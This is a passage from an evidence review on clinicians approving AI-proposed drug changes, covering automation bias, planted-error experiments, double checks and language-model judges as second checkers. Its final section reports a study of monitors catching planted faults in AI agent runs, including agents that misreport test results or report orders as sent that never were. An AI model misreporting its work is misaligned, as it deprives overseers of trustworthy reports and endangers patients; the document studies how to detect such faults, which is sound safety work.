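| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how good the software has to be. If it flags a share *q* of unsafe orders and fails on the rest, then:

average share missed = 8.3% × q + 77.8% × (1 − q)

That equals the 49.1% missed without alerts when *q* is about 41%, so software that flags more than 41% of unsafe orders would reduce the total number missed, although patients whose problem it overlooks would be worse off than before. The estimate assumes that students respond the same way however reliable the software is. Each missed error in the experiment also came with a false alarm, which may have drawn attention away from the real problem.

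Students checked the drug reference less when they had alerts. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a further analysis of the same experiment, covers the cases in which students opened the reference. They spent 34% of their time reading it without alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with wrong ones. Reading it helped, but when students opened the page that contradicted a false alarm, 46% still left out the safe drug.

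Qualified clinicians make similar mistakes with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read ECGs. Clinicians accepted the computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants in 10%.

### Deliberately wrong advice to qualified clinicians

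*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for drug dosing. The researchers put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written all six recommendations and made two of them dangerously high or low.

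The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the dose being stopped. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

Suppose doctors performed equally well with an AI that errs as often as the Malaysian vancomycin system, which broke a safety limit in 17% of cases. Out of 100 recommendations, they would stop 14 of the 17 dangerous ones, letting three through, and 24 of the 83 safe ones. Some of the refusals of safe recommendations might be reasonable, because nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis and the doctors' own first choices varied widely.

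Doctors would probably catch fewer errors in practice. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses and acknowledge that this may have inflated detection. The doctors also had no time pressure, and each had chosen a dose before seeing the AI's. A plausible mistake, such as the apixaban reduction, is much harder for a reviewer to notice.

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested a simpler task, in which 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of dispensed pills with a reference image and accepted or rejected each one. Working alone, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong pills. When an AI with a plain yes-or-no display wrongly approved a pill, they rejected it 76.7% of the time, but this drop is uncertain because it rests on only 30 decisions. Wrong rejections by the AI had a clearer effect. Pharmacists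 accepted 94.6% of correct pills when working alone but 81.2% when the plain AI wrongly rejected them. Matching pills is a visual task, so the results are better evidence about attention than about judging doses.

A randomised trial of language-model advice found a larger loss, but it tested diagnosis, not prescribing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on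 those cases were about 28 points lower.

All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, but the course clearly did not fully protect them from the AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have read the planted errors.

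Clinicians in working clinics also sometimes follow harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where GPT-4o advised clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without a medical degree. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 records, most often an unsuitable medicine. The officers appeared to follow this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it influenced 58% of the 115 final records. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The reviewers worked from notes, so they could not always tell why an officer had made a decision.

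### Experience, workload and the AI's own accuracy

In the London simulation, senior and junior doctors stopped similar shares of the unsafe doses, but the juniors were much more likely to ask for a second opinion (70% against 28%). Asking helps only if a senior colleague is available, and it did not fully protect the juniors from pressure. When the researcher playing the nurse tried to talk doctors out of stopping an unsafe dose, two of them, both junior, gave in.

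The evidence on workload is mixed. Lyell and colleagues gave students either three or eight drugs to prescribe and interrupted some of them with a dose calculation, but neither the number of drugs nor the interruptions affected automation bias. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* cites an analysis in which students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them. They may have found the task easy because they were not checking carefully. However, a nine-patient experiment cannot reproduce the end of a long shift or a queue of 80 requests. On the London cardiac wards, prescribers overrode more alerts during ward rounds than at other times.

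Nearly all these experiments contain far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. A third of the sepsis recommendations were unsafe, and half the cases in the altered-advice group of the Pakistani trial contained errors. Lester and colleagues lowered their AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. At the original accuracy, a pharmacist would see one wrong prediction in about 65 pills instead of one in five. Clinicians who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them, so detection rates in practice may be lower.

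Patients could still be safer with a more accurate AI, even if its reviewers are less alert. If 17% of recommendations are dangerous and reviewers stop 83% of those, about three dangerous recommendations get through for every 100 the AI makes. If a better model makes only two dangerous recommendations in 100 and reviewers stop half, one gets through. But the hospital could mistake the lower number for good reviewing, and it would then be unprepared if an update made the model less accurate.

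### Explanations can persuade without helping

Explaining an AI recommendation may have no effect on clinicians, or may make the recommendation more convincing instead of helping them see where it is wrong. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 study of 86 intensive care doctors, compared AI dose advice with and without an explanation. Doctors changed their fluid dose by 90 ml an hour after plain advice and by 85 ml an hour after explained advice. They changed the other drug by the same amount with or without an explanation. They spent about the same time on each case, 79 seconds with plain advice and 83 seconds with explained advice.

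Eye-tracking suggests why explanations may do little to help clinicians catch mistakes. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors in their study. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or check the patient's chart or monitor more often to work out what was wrong. In diagnosis, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

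Citations have a stronger influence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors questions about skin disease, mostly on diagnosis or treatment. Each doctor answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change the original answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

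Most of the harm came from wrong AI answers that appeared to have support. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and doctors whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its citations generously.

Checking citations is still worthwhile, because the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% where they did not. But a genuine citation may not fit the patient. In the apixaban error, the AI could have quoted a real guideline passage about reducing the dose when creatinine is high, and the approver would then have had to notice that the patient met only one of the criteria.

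### When clinicians discard good advice

Reviewers can also make AI advice worse. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same Kenyan network as the record review, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts examined 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000.

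Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the difference favoured the AI but was not statistically significant. Officers' failure to use good advice may partly explain the lack of a clear benefit, though most patients would have recovered anyway.

Doctors in the United States also left out good suggestions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 generalist doctors to plan tests, medicines and follow-up for cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists. Doctors who could consult GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but several AI systems scored higher on their own. The doctors who used the AI averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it. If they had added every suggestion it made to their own plans, they would have scored higher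 than they did, and higher than the AI, because each had thought of things the other missed.

The skin-disease results fit this pattern. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, the AI was right 87.5% of the time, calculated from Chanda and colleagues' figures. With its help, the doctors were right in 82.6% of all their answers. The two sets of answers are not identical, but the doctors evidently did better with the AI's help, though not as well as the AI itself.

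*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes another test, which compared pharmacists, a language model, and the two together on 91 prescribing errors in 40 fictional cases. Pharmacists working with the model scored higher than either did alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists working alone, but their overall accuracy was only 61%.

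AI also reduced omissions in the Nairobi clinics where it had lowered treatment errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with the assistant left key details out of 58.9% of patient histories, compared with 69.1% for clinicians without it. They omitted an important test in 32.9% of visits, compared with 36.5% without the assistant.

In the pharmacist and Nairobi studies, the AI checked what a person had ordered or written for problems. An approval gate reverses these roles, and the clinician checks a change that the AI proposes. Good results from an AI that checks prescriptions therefore do not show that clinicians can reliably check an AI that writes them.

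### Do clinicians lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 observational study led by Krzysztof Budzyń covered experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

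The fall is large enough to worry about, but the study had no control group, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of it. Spotting a growth on video is also a different skill from judging a dose. Still, an approver needs to sense that 4 g of vancomycin a day is too much for most patients, and a pharmacist who no longer calculates vancomycin doses might gradually lose that sense. A hospital can check for this by having clinicians handle some cases without AI each month and comparing their accuracy over time.

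### Remedies

Some hospitals may want clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it does not anchor their judgment. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier diagnostic experiments with opposite results. In one, doctors were more accurate when they made their own diagnosis first. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's reading from the start, because those who decided first rarely changed their minds.

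Kim and colleagues tested 50 pharmacists on pill images. In one version, the AI showed its advice only when its answer differed from the pharmacist's decision. When the pharmacist was right and the AI was wrong, trust fell by about two points more on a 100-point scale than when the pharmacist had seen the same kind of bad advice from the start. This difference is small, and the experiment measured trust, not accuracy. Having clinicians decide first seems reasonable for a few high-risk changes. For example, a cardiologist could enter a new digoxin dose before seeing the AI's recommendation of 125 µg. But the doctors in the sepsis simulation had all decided first, and they still failed to stop 17% of the unsafe doses.

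The screen should show the raw laboratory values beside the recommendation, because nobody can judge a phenytoin increase without the latest level, and doctors in the simulation did not go back to the chart after seeing unsafe advice. Displaying the values does not ensure that anyone uses them, however, since some students read the right reference page and still made the error. The system could instead require the approver to type in the latest potassium result, or confirm the date of the last dose change, before the approval button becomes active. That would at least make the approver find the number, though people may come to do it mechanically.

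Some experimental evidence supports flagging uncertainty. In Lester and colleagues' experiment, half the pharmacists saw a chart of the AI's confidence as well as its answer, while the rest saw a plain display. When the AI had approved a wrong pill, pharmacists with the chart rejected it in 25 of 30 decisions (83.3%), compared with 23 of 30 (76.7%) for the plain display, a difference of only two decisions. The evidence of a benefit was stronger when the AI had wrongly rejected a correct pill, because each group made 240 of these decisions. Pharmacists with the chart accepted 86.2% of those pills, compared with 81.2% for the plain display. Over the whole task, though, pharmacists with the plain display were correct slightly more often (94.2% against 93.1%).

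A stronger warning signal improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a randomised trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it containing deliberate errors (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). One group also saw the model's usual benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

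The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The other models also use the same record, so they would lack some of the same information. If a hospital clinic supplies a patient's insulin and the record does not mention it, all three might give a green light to a second supply, which might make the approver less likely to ring the patient.

A hospital can also insert known errors to test its reviewers. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. In a prescribing system, the approval gate would mark each planted proposal so that it could never become an order, even if a clinician approved it. The clinician would learn the result immediately. The test should include plausible errors, because a clinician who catches a tenfold overdose might still miss the apixaban mistake. It should also include correct proposals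 that look unusual, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

One person's score would be imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 58% and 92%. A hospital would learn more by pooling results across reviewers, which could show whether detection is worse at night or after the fiftieth approval of a shift. Planting many errors would also take up clinicians' time and make errors seem more common than they are, which could make detection look better than it usually is.

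Capping approvals per hour would limit the most obvious form of rushed review. At three minutes a case, one clinician can review 20 changes an hour, so 200 changes a day would need ten hours of clinicians' time. A hospital that assigns only two hours allows 36 seconds for each change. But the sepsis doctors let some extreme doses through even without time pressure, so a cap cannot guarantee careful review. It could also delay urgent changes unless the hospital provides more reviewers or sends fewer low-risk changes for approval.

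### When is faster approval a gain?

Careful checking can use up the time that AI saves clinicians on writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, with three doctors and 24 reports on how well patients were following their treatment. Doctors typically need at least 15 minutes to write such a report by hand. The AI, a small open model (Qwen3-8B), drafted the text and placed charts of the patient's readings beside it. It did not propose or order drug changes.

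The doctors changed only about 8% of the content and found one minor safety concern. Yet they reported no time saving, with an average rating of 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant the same as writing by hand. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which the doctors felt they had to check every word because they remained responsible for it. The study relied on the doctors' own ratings and did not time them. It also planted no errors, so it cannot show how many mistakes a full check would have caught.

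If a later version cut the work from 15 minutes to 5 per report, it would save four hours over 24 reports. That would be a real gain if the time saved came from typing and searching for results, and if the doctors still caught as many planted errors. The pharmacists who saw the AI's confidence chart provide a small example. They worked faster than pharmacists without AI in most situations, and when the AI correctly flagged a wrong pill, they rejected it more often (96.1% against 81.2%). They were not faster when the AI wrongly flagged a correct pill, where the mismatch gave them a reason to look again.

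A review is probably shallow if the clinician spends the same few seconds on a vitamin renewal as on a phenytoin increase, or approves a change without opening the results it depends on. Another check is how often clinicians edit or reject proposals. If an audit finds that 17% of the AI's proposals are unsafe but clinicians change or reject only 2%, at least 15 of every 100 proposals are unsafe and approved unchanged.

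## When should a second person approve, and does a second check catch more errors?

A hospital can require a second approver to catch bad recommendations that the first one misses. The second person catches many of these if they work out the answer separately, but staff rarely do this. In one children's hospital, only 1% of mandatory double checks were independent, and the mandatory checks made no measurable difference to errors. A second approval is therefore worth requiring for a small share of drug changes, and only if the second approver has to check the recommendation independently instead of just agreeing.

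### What counts as a second check

Under dual control, the software releases a change only after two authorised people have approved it, but they can both approve it without checking it carefully. In an independent double check, the second person works out an answer without seeing the first person's. Routine pharmacist verification, in which a pharmacist reviews an order before the pharmacy supplies the drug, is a useful safeguard, but it is not independent because the pharmacist starts from the prescriber's dose.

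Suppose an AI system proposes cutting a patient's warfarin from 35 to 28 mg a week. Under dual control alone, the second approver might see "28 mg, approved by pharmacist" and add a signature. In an independent double check, the second approver would see the INR results, current dose and drug list, and would enter a dose before seeing the AI's proposal or the pharmacist's answer.

Many clinicians do not see why a second check should be independent. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. If a nurse shows a colleague a syringe and asks them to check that it contains 5 units of insulin, the check is not independent, because the colleague already knows the expected answer.

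### ISMP's advice is to use few checks

ISMP does not recommend double-checking every high-alert medicine. Staff who have to check everything run out of time and start signing without looking, so ISMP reserves the check for a few tasks where an error would do the most harm. Its examples include opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy given into a vein.

The hospital should first decide which error it wants to catch and whether a second person is the best way to catch it. Barcode scanning is more reliable for confirming the drug and the patient, while a second person is better able to notice a wrongly programmed pump. ISMP describes a chemotherapy service where the prescriber, the record system, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists might all calculate or check the patient's body surface area, but nobody checks that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Using one of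 those checks to confirm the schedule instead would make patients safer without adding another check.

In a 2026 survey of 89 Italian newborn units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. This is weak evidence for double checks, because units with no double check did not clearly differ from those that checked every drug. Units with more errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or units with targeted checks may report errors more diligently.

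### Triggers for a second opinion

A hospital can write its escalation conditions for NTI drugs into the approval software. Protocols for human prescribers already contain many of these conditions. NHS England's *National shared care protocol* (2022) divides responsibility for lithium between GPs and specialists. In Pennsylvania, Mount Nittany Medical Center's *Anticoagulation Clinic Policy and Procedure* (2001, last reviewed in 2020) lets pharmacists adjust warfarin but requires a doctor's approval in certain cases. The University of Toledo Medical Center's *Anticoagulation Management by Anticoagulation Clinic Staff* (2022) gives nurses a table of small warfarin adjustments and brings in a pharmacist or doctor for new or unstable patients.

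UConn Health's *Warfarin Collaborative Practice Dosing Protocol* (2015) requires a current INR before a pharmacist verifies a dose adjustment. UW Health's hospital protocol, *Warfarin Management*, defines a current INR as one from the same calendar day as the dose.

| Trigger | Example rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The drug itself | The specialist decides every change of lithium dose or formulation, unless agreed otherwise with the GP | Published: NHS England |
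| Size of the change | Two people approve a change of more than 20% in the weekly warfarin dose | Illustrative |
| Level outside range | A doctor approves the plan if INR is 5.0 or above, or 1.5 or below with a target of 2–3 | Published: Mount Nittany Medical Center |
| Falling kidney function | The GP contacts the specialist if a lithium patient's estimated filtration rate is below 45 mL/min or falling | Published: NHS England |
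| Falling liver function | Two people approve any tacrolimus change if bilirubin has doubled since the last one | Illustrative |
| New interacting drug | The GP consults the specialist before adding an anti-inflammatory painkiller or a diuretic to lithium | Published: NHS England |
| Missing test | The warfarin adjustment waits for a current INR | Published: UConn Health |
| AI and first reviewer disagree | A second person decides if their doses differ by more than 10% | Illustrative |

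The published rules mostly require staff to refer the case to someone more senior, but don't require that person to work out the dose independently. Their thresholds also differ. At Mount Nittany, a doctor has to approve the plan for a patient with an INR of 5.5. At UConn Health, pharmacists need to notify the prescriber only if the INR is above 6, the patient has signs of bleeding or clotting, or the pharmacist needs clinical advice. For lithium, Nottinghamshire APC's *Lithium Prescribing Guideline* advises stopping the drug immediately if the level is above 1.5 mmol/L. NHS England asks GPs to contact the specialist about any level above the patient's own target, and to consider sending the patient to hospital at 2.0 mmol/L.

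If a test result such as an INR is missing, the drug change should wait for it without going to a second approver, who would lack the same information. The software can order the test and return the case to the first reviewer when the result arrives.

Requiring a second approval only when a pharmacist changes the AI's dose gives pharmacists an incentive to accept the dose unchanged, because they then don't have to wait for a colleague. Having a colleague review a random sample of accepted doses would weaken that incentive and show how often both the AI and the pharmacist were wrong.

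### One warfarin patient

A 68-year-old woman might take 35 mg of warfarin a week to prevent a stroke, with a target INR of 2 to 3. The drug needs very different handling depending on what has changed.

| Situation | AI's proposal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| INR 3.4 at a second visit in a row; nothing else has changed | 32.5 mg a week, a cut of 7% | One approval, by the clinic pharmacist |
| INR 2.6; she starts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole today | 24.5 mg a week, a cut of 30% | Two independent approvals, by the pharmacist and a doctor |
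| INR 5.4, no bleeding | Withhold two doses, then 28 mg a week | The pharmacist withholds today's dose; pharmacist and doctor both approve the plan |
| INR 5.4 and black stools | Withhold warfarin | Urgent specialist review in hospital |

The 7% cut fits Mount Nittany's dosing table, which allows a cut of 5% to 15% for an INR of 3.1 to 3.5. The clinic would usually not change the dose after a single reading that close to the target.

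Only the illustrative rules require two approvals for the antibiotic case. UConn Health's protocol suggests changing the weekly dose by about 30% for most interacting drugs, but the reference answer in Wu and colleagues' similar test case was a cut of 10% to 20%, which would bring this woman's weekly dose down to between 28 and 31.5 mg. Two competent people could therefore choose different doses, and comparing their answers would reveal the disagreement before she takes the first tablet. They also need to agree on when to test her INR and when to raise the dose again after the antibiotic course ends.

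Under Mount Nittany's policy, the INR of 5.4 needs a doctor's approval and, where possible, a repeat test on blood from a vein, in case the finger-prick result is wrong. Suspected bleeding requires a call to the doctor whatever the INR. The example adds sending the woman straight to hospital, because black stools on warfarin can mean bleeding in the gut and she should not wait in an approval queue.

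One person should be able to withhold a dose when poisoning is suspected, even if restarting the drug needs approval from two. NHS England tells GPs who suspect lithium poisoning to withhold the drug and then discuss it urgently with the specialist. NHS Dorset's *Lithium Shared Care Protocol* (2025) includes the same instruction.

### How much two checkers miss together

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of dangerous errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share that gets past both is larger:

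both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both always miss the same errors. If p is 10% and r is 0.5, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of errors. Out of 1,000 dangerous errors, the first checker misses 100. A second checker catches 90 of those if the misses are unrelated, but only 45 if r is 0.5.

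A small share of errors that neither approver can detect is enough to produce that correlation. In a hypothetical set of 1,900 dangerous proposals, 100 are wrong because of a fact missing from the record, such as insulin supplied by a hospital clinic, and both approvers miss all 100. Each also misses 90 of the other 1,800, without influencing the other. Each approver therefore misses 190 of 1,900, or 10%. Both miss the same 100 plus four or five others, or 5.5% of the total. A third approver reading the same screen would still miss those 100.

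ISMP similarly distinguishes random slips, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as misreading a confusing label. A second person rarely repeats the slip but may well misread the same label.

Showing both approvers the same AI answer further increases the correlation between their errors. The summary omits the same facts for both, and automation bias pulls both towards the same dose. Two doctors who each missed 17% of unsafe doses, as in the London sepsis simulation, would together let through 2.9% of them if their misses were independent, and about 10% if the correlation were 0.5. The 0.5 is an assumption, and the real correlation will depend on the task and on what each person sees.

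### What studies of nurses found

Most research on double-checking covers nurses who are about to give a drug. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 hospital studies and rated only three of them as good quality. None measured harm to patients.

The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses of tablets, inhalers and creams on three Australian wards for older people. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when they double-checked and 2.98 when one nurse checked alone. Errors fell on all the wards as the trial went on, perhaps because staff knew researchers were watching. The researchers learned of some kinds of error only if staff reported them.

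In a trial of 5,238 insulin injections, double-checking first appeared to be associated with fewer errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after researchers adjusted for some nurses giving many of the injections. The way errors were counted also favoured double-checking, because nurses in that group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the other group.

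In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Nurses working under a single-check rule caught 9% of the wrong doses and 54% of the wrong drugs. Those working under a double-check rule caught all of the wrong drugs but still only 33% of the wrong doses. The sample was small, and the double-checked drug was insulin while the single-checked drug was midazolam, a sedative, so nurses may have been more careful with insulin regardless of the rule.

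Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP agreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies were scarce, but still supported using double checks selectively. Both positions are reasonable, since weak studies cannot show that a careful check fails.

The best evidence from ordinary hospital work is Westbrook and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, and a reviewer then compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses.

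Nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but 92.5% of these checks were "primed", meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer. Only 36 checks (1%) were independent, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether independent checks work. Required double-checking did not significantly reduce errors (odds ratio 0.89, where a value below 1 means fewer errors; 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), though a moderate benefit is still possible.

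Double-checking was associated with fewer errors when it was optional (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may choose a second check when something worries them, and then check carefully. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in general, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

Simulations show that staff may check very little during a "completed" double check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had mentioned the incorrect step to each other without noticing that it was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the opioid double check, and fewer than half checked the dose.

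### Checking the prescription is a different job

A bedside check cannot catch a bad prescription if the nurses only compare the drug with the order. If a clinician wrongly approves phenytoin 450 mg, two nurses can independently confirm that they have 450 mg and then give it. Whoever approves an AI's proposal has to decide whether the order suits the patient.

That is probably harder to check. In the nurse simulation, the nurses doing the double check caught every wrong vial, which they could spot by reading the label, but few of the wrong doses, which they could spot only by calculating the right dose from the patient's weight. But an approver usually has more time than a nurse preparing a drug, and has the patient's record open.

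Pharmacy studies report much better results, though mostly for dispensing. ISMP cites one in which an independent check caught 95% of dispensing errors and cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. In another, checkers found 95% of the errors that researchers had planted in medication carts and sample orders, regardless of workload or time on shift. In related research, however, pharmacists rechecked 5,700 finished prescriptions awaiting collection and found errors in 4.2%.

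ISMP uses the 95% figure to argue that a check could reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%, but its table contains far lower figures for other tasks. A second person caught 58% of drug errors during anaesthesia. Nurses looking for wrong-patient errors in a simulation caught 15% with a general checklist and 80% with one that told them to compare the patient's identifiers. For an AI-proposed tacrolimus change, a prompt to "check the blood level, when it was taken and any new antifungal" should therefore work better than "confirm dose appropriate".

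Pharmacists can also take over the dosing. *Impact of a pharmacist-driven warfarin management protocol* describes a hospital where the share of INR results in range rose from 27.8% to 38.5% after pharmacists began dosing warfarin, and the share at 5 or above fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. Moderately high results, between 3 and 5, became more common, rising from 13.2% to 19.9%. This before-and-after comparison supports giving warfarin dosing to trained pharmacists, but it did not test a second check.

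A second person who finds an error must also get the order stopped. In the Philadelphia trial, pharmacists' phone calls stopped few of the risky orders in the first ten minutes. Dual control gives the second person more power than a phone call does, because the order stays blocked until they agree.

### The cost in time and responsibility

Each double check in Westbrook and colleagues' study took 6.4 minutes on average. On the Australian wards, double-checking was associated with 0.86 fewer errors per 1,000 doses, or one fewer error for about every 1,160 doses checked. Together, these figures give about 124 hours of checking for each error prevented, though the estimate is crude because the two studies covered different patients and periods. Koyama and colleagues note that only about 1% to 4% of administration errors cause harm, but a wrong tacrolimus dose would matter more than most errors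 with tablets and creams. Even so, the estimate shows why double-checking every dose is a poor use of nurses' time.

If a second approval also took 6.4 minutes, a hospital with 200 AI-recommended changes a day would need about 21 hours of staff time daily to give every change a second approval. If triggers selected one change in ten for a second approval, it would need about two hours.

Waiting for the second person can take longer than the check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks when no colleague was free, someone interrupted them or they were too busy. UConn Health's pharmacists take new warfarin consultations from 7:30 a.m. to 5:30 p.m. Overnight, a pharmacist judges only whether the first dose is appropriate, and the day shift does the rest. Mount Nittany's policy names the referring clinician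 as a substitute when the clinic's medical director is unavailable. A dual-control rule needs a named substitute at every hour, or clinicians will start classifying urgent changes as exceptions.

Responsibility can also weaken when two people share it. Among the reasons, ISMP lists excessive trust in a colleague, reluctance to question someone senior and the belief that the other person will catch any mistake. By the earlier formula, if a lone approver misses 10% of errors, but two approvers who rely on each other miss 20% each with a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss 12%. The hospital would be paying for a second approver while patients were slightly less safe than with one.

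Giving the two people different jobs should help. The first could decide whether the change makes sense for this patient, taking into account anything the patient says that is not in the record. The second could work out the dose from the laboratory results before seeing the proposal. Each would then be responsible for a specific question, so it would be clearer who had missed an error than if both had signed for the whole change.

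### Can software be the second checker?

If software did the second check, an urgent change would not have to wait for a colleague. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this idea on AI agents working in a simulated health-record system. The study took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Six open-weight language models judged whether each run was safe, and a separate program applied fixed rules to the same runs.

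| Planted error | Number | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Test result misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as done but never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
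| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The rules and the language-model judges together caught 97% of errors. The rules missed 29% and the judges 13%, so if their misses were unrelated, about 3.8% of errors would have escaped both, compared with the actual figure of about 3%. Adding more language models helped much less. Six judges together scored about 0.85 on a measure that subtracts false alarms from correct detections, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A hospital would therefore gain more from pairing a language model with fixed rules than from using several similar models.

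The errors that escaped both checks must all have been misreported results, since no other type did. For instance, an agent might read a potassium of 3.1 and report 4.1. In nine of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noticed the contradiction but passed the run anyway. This is another reason to show human approvers the raw laboratory values.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. They detected faults much better when they could see the record system's actual responses. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve detection overall, and it made the judges worse at spotting misreported results. A software checker should therefore receive the patient's data without the first AI's explanation. The same rule might help human second checkers, but this experiment did not test them.

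The results do not justify letting a language model approve drugs alone. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the fixed rules caught. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right. The study used short tasks with one planted error each, and its dose errors involved potassium and magnesium, not NTI drugs. Ghafouri selected correct runs partly because they passed the fixed rules, so the study cannot show how often those rules would block a good order. Newer models may judge better.

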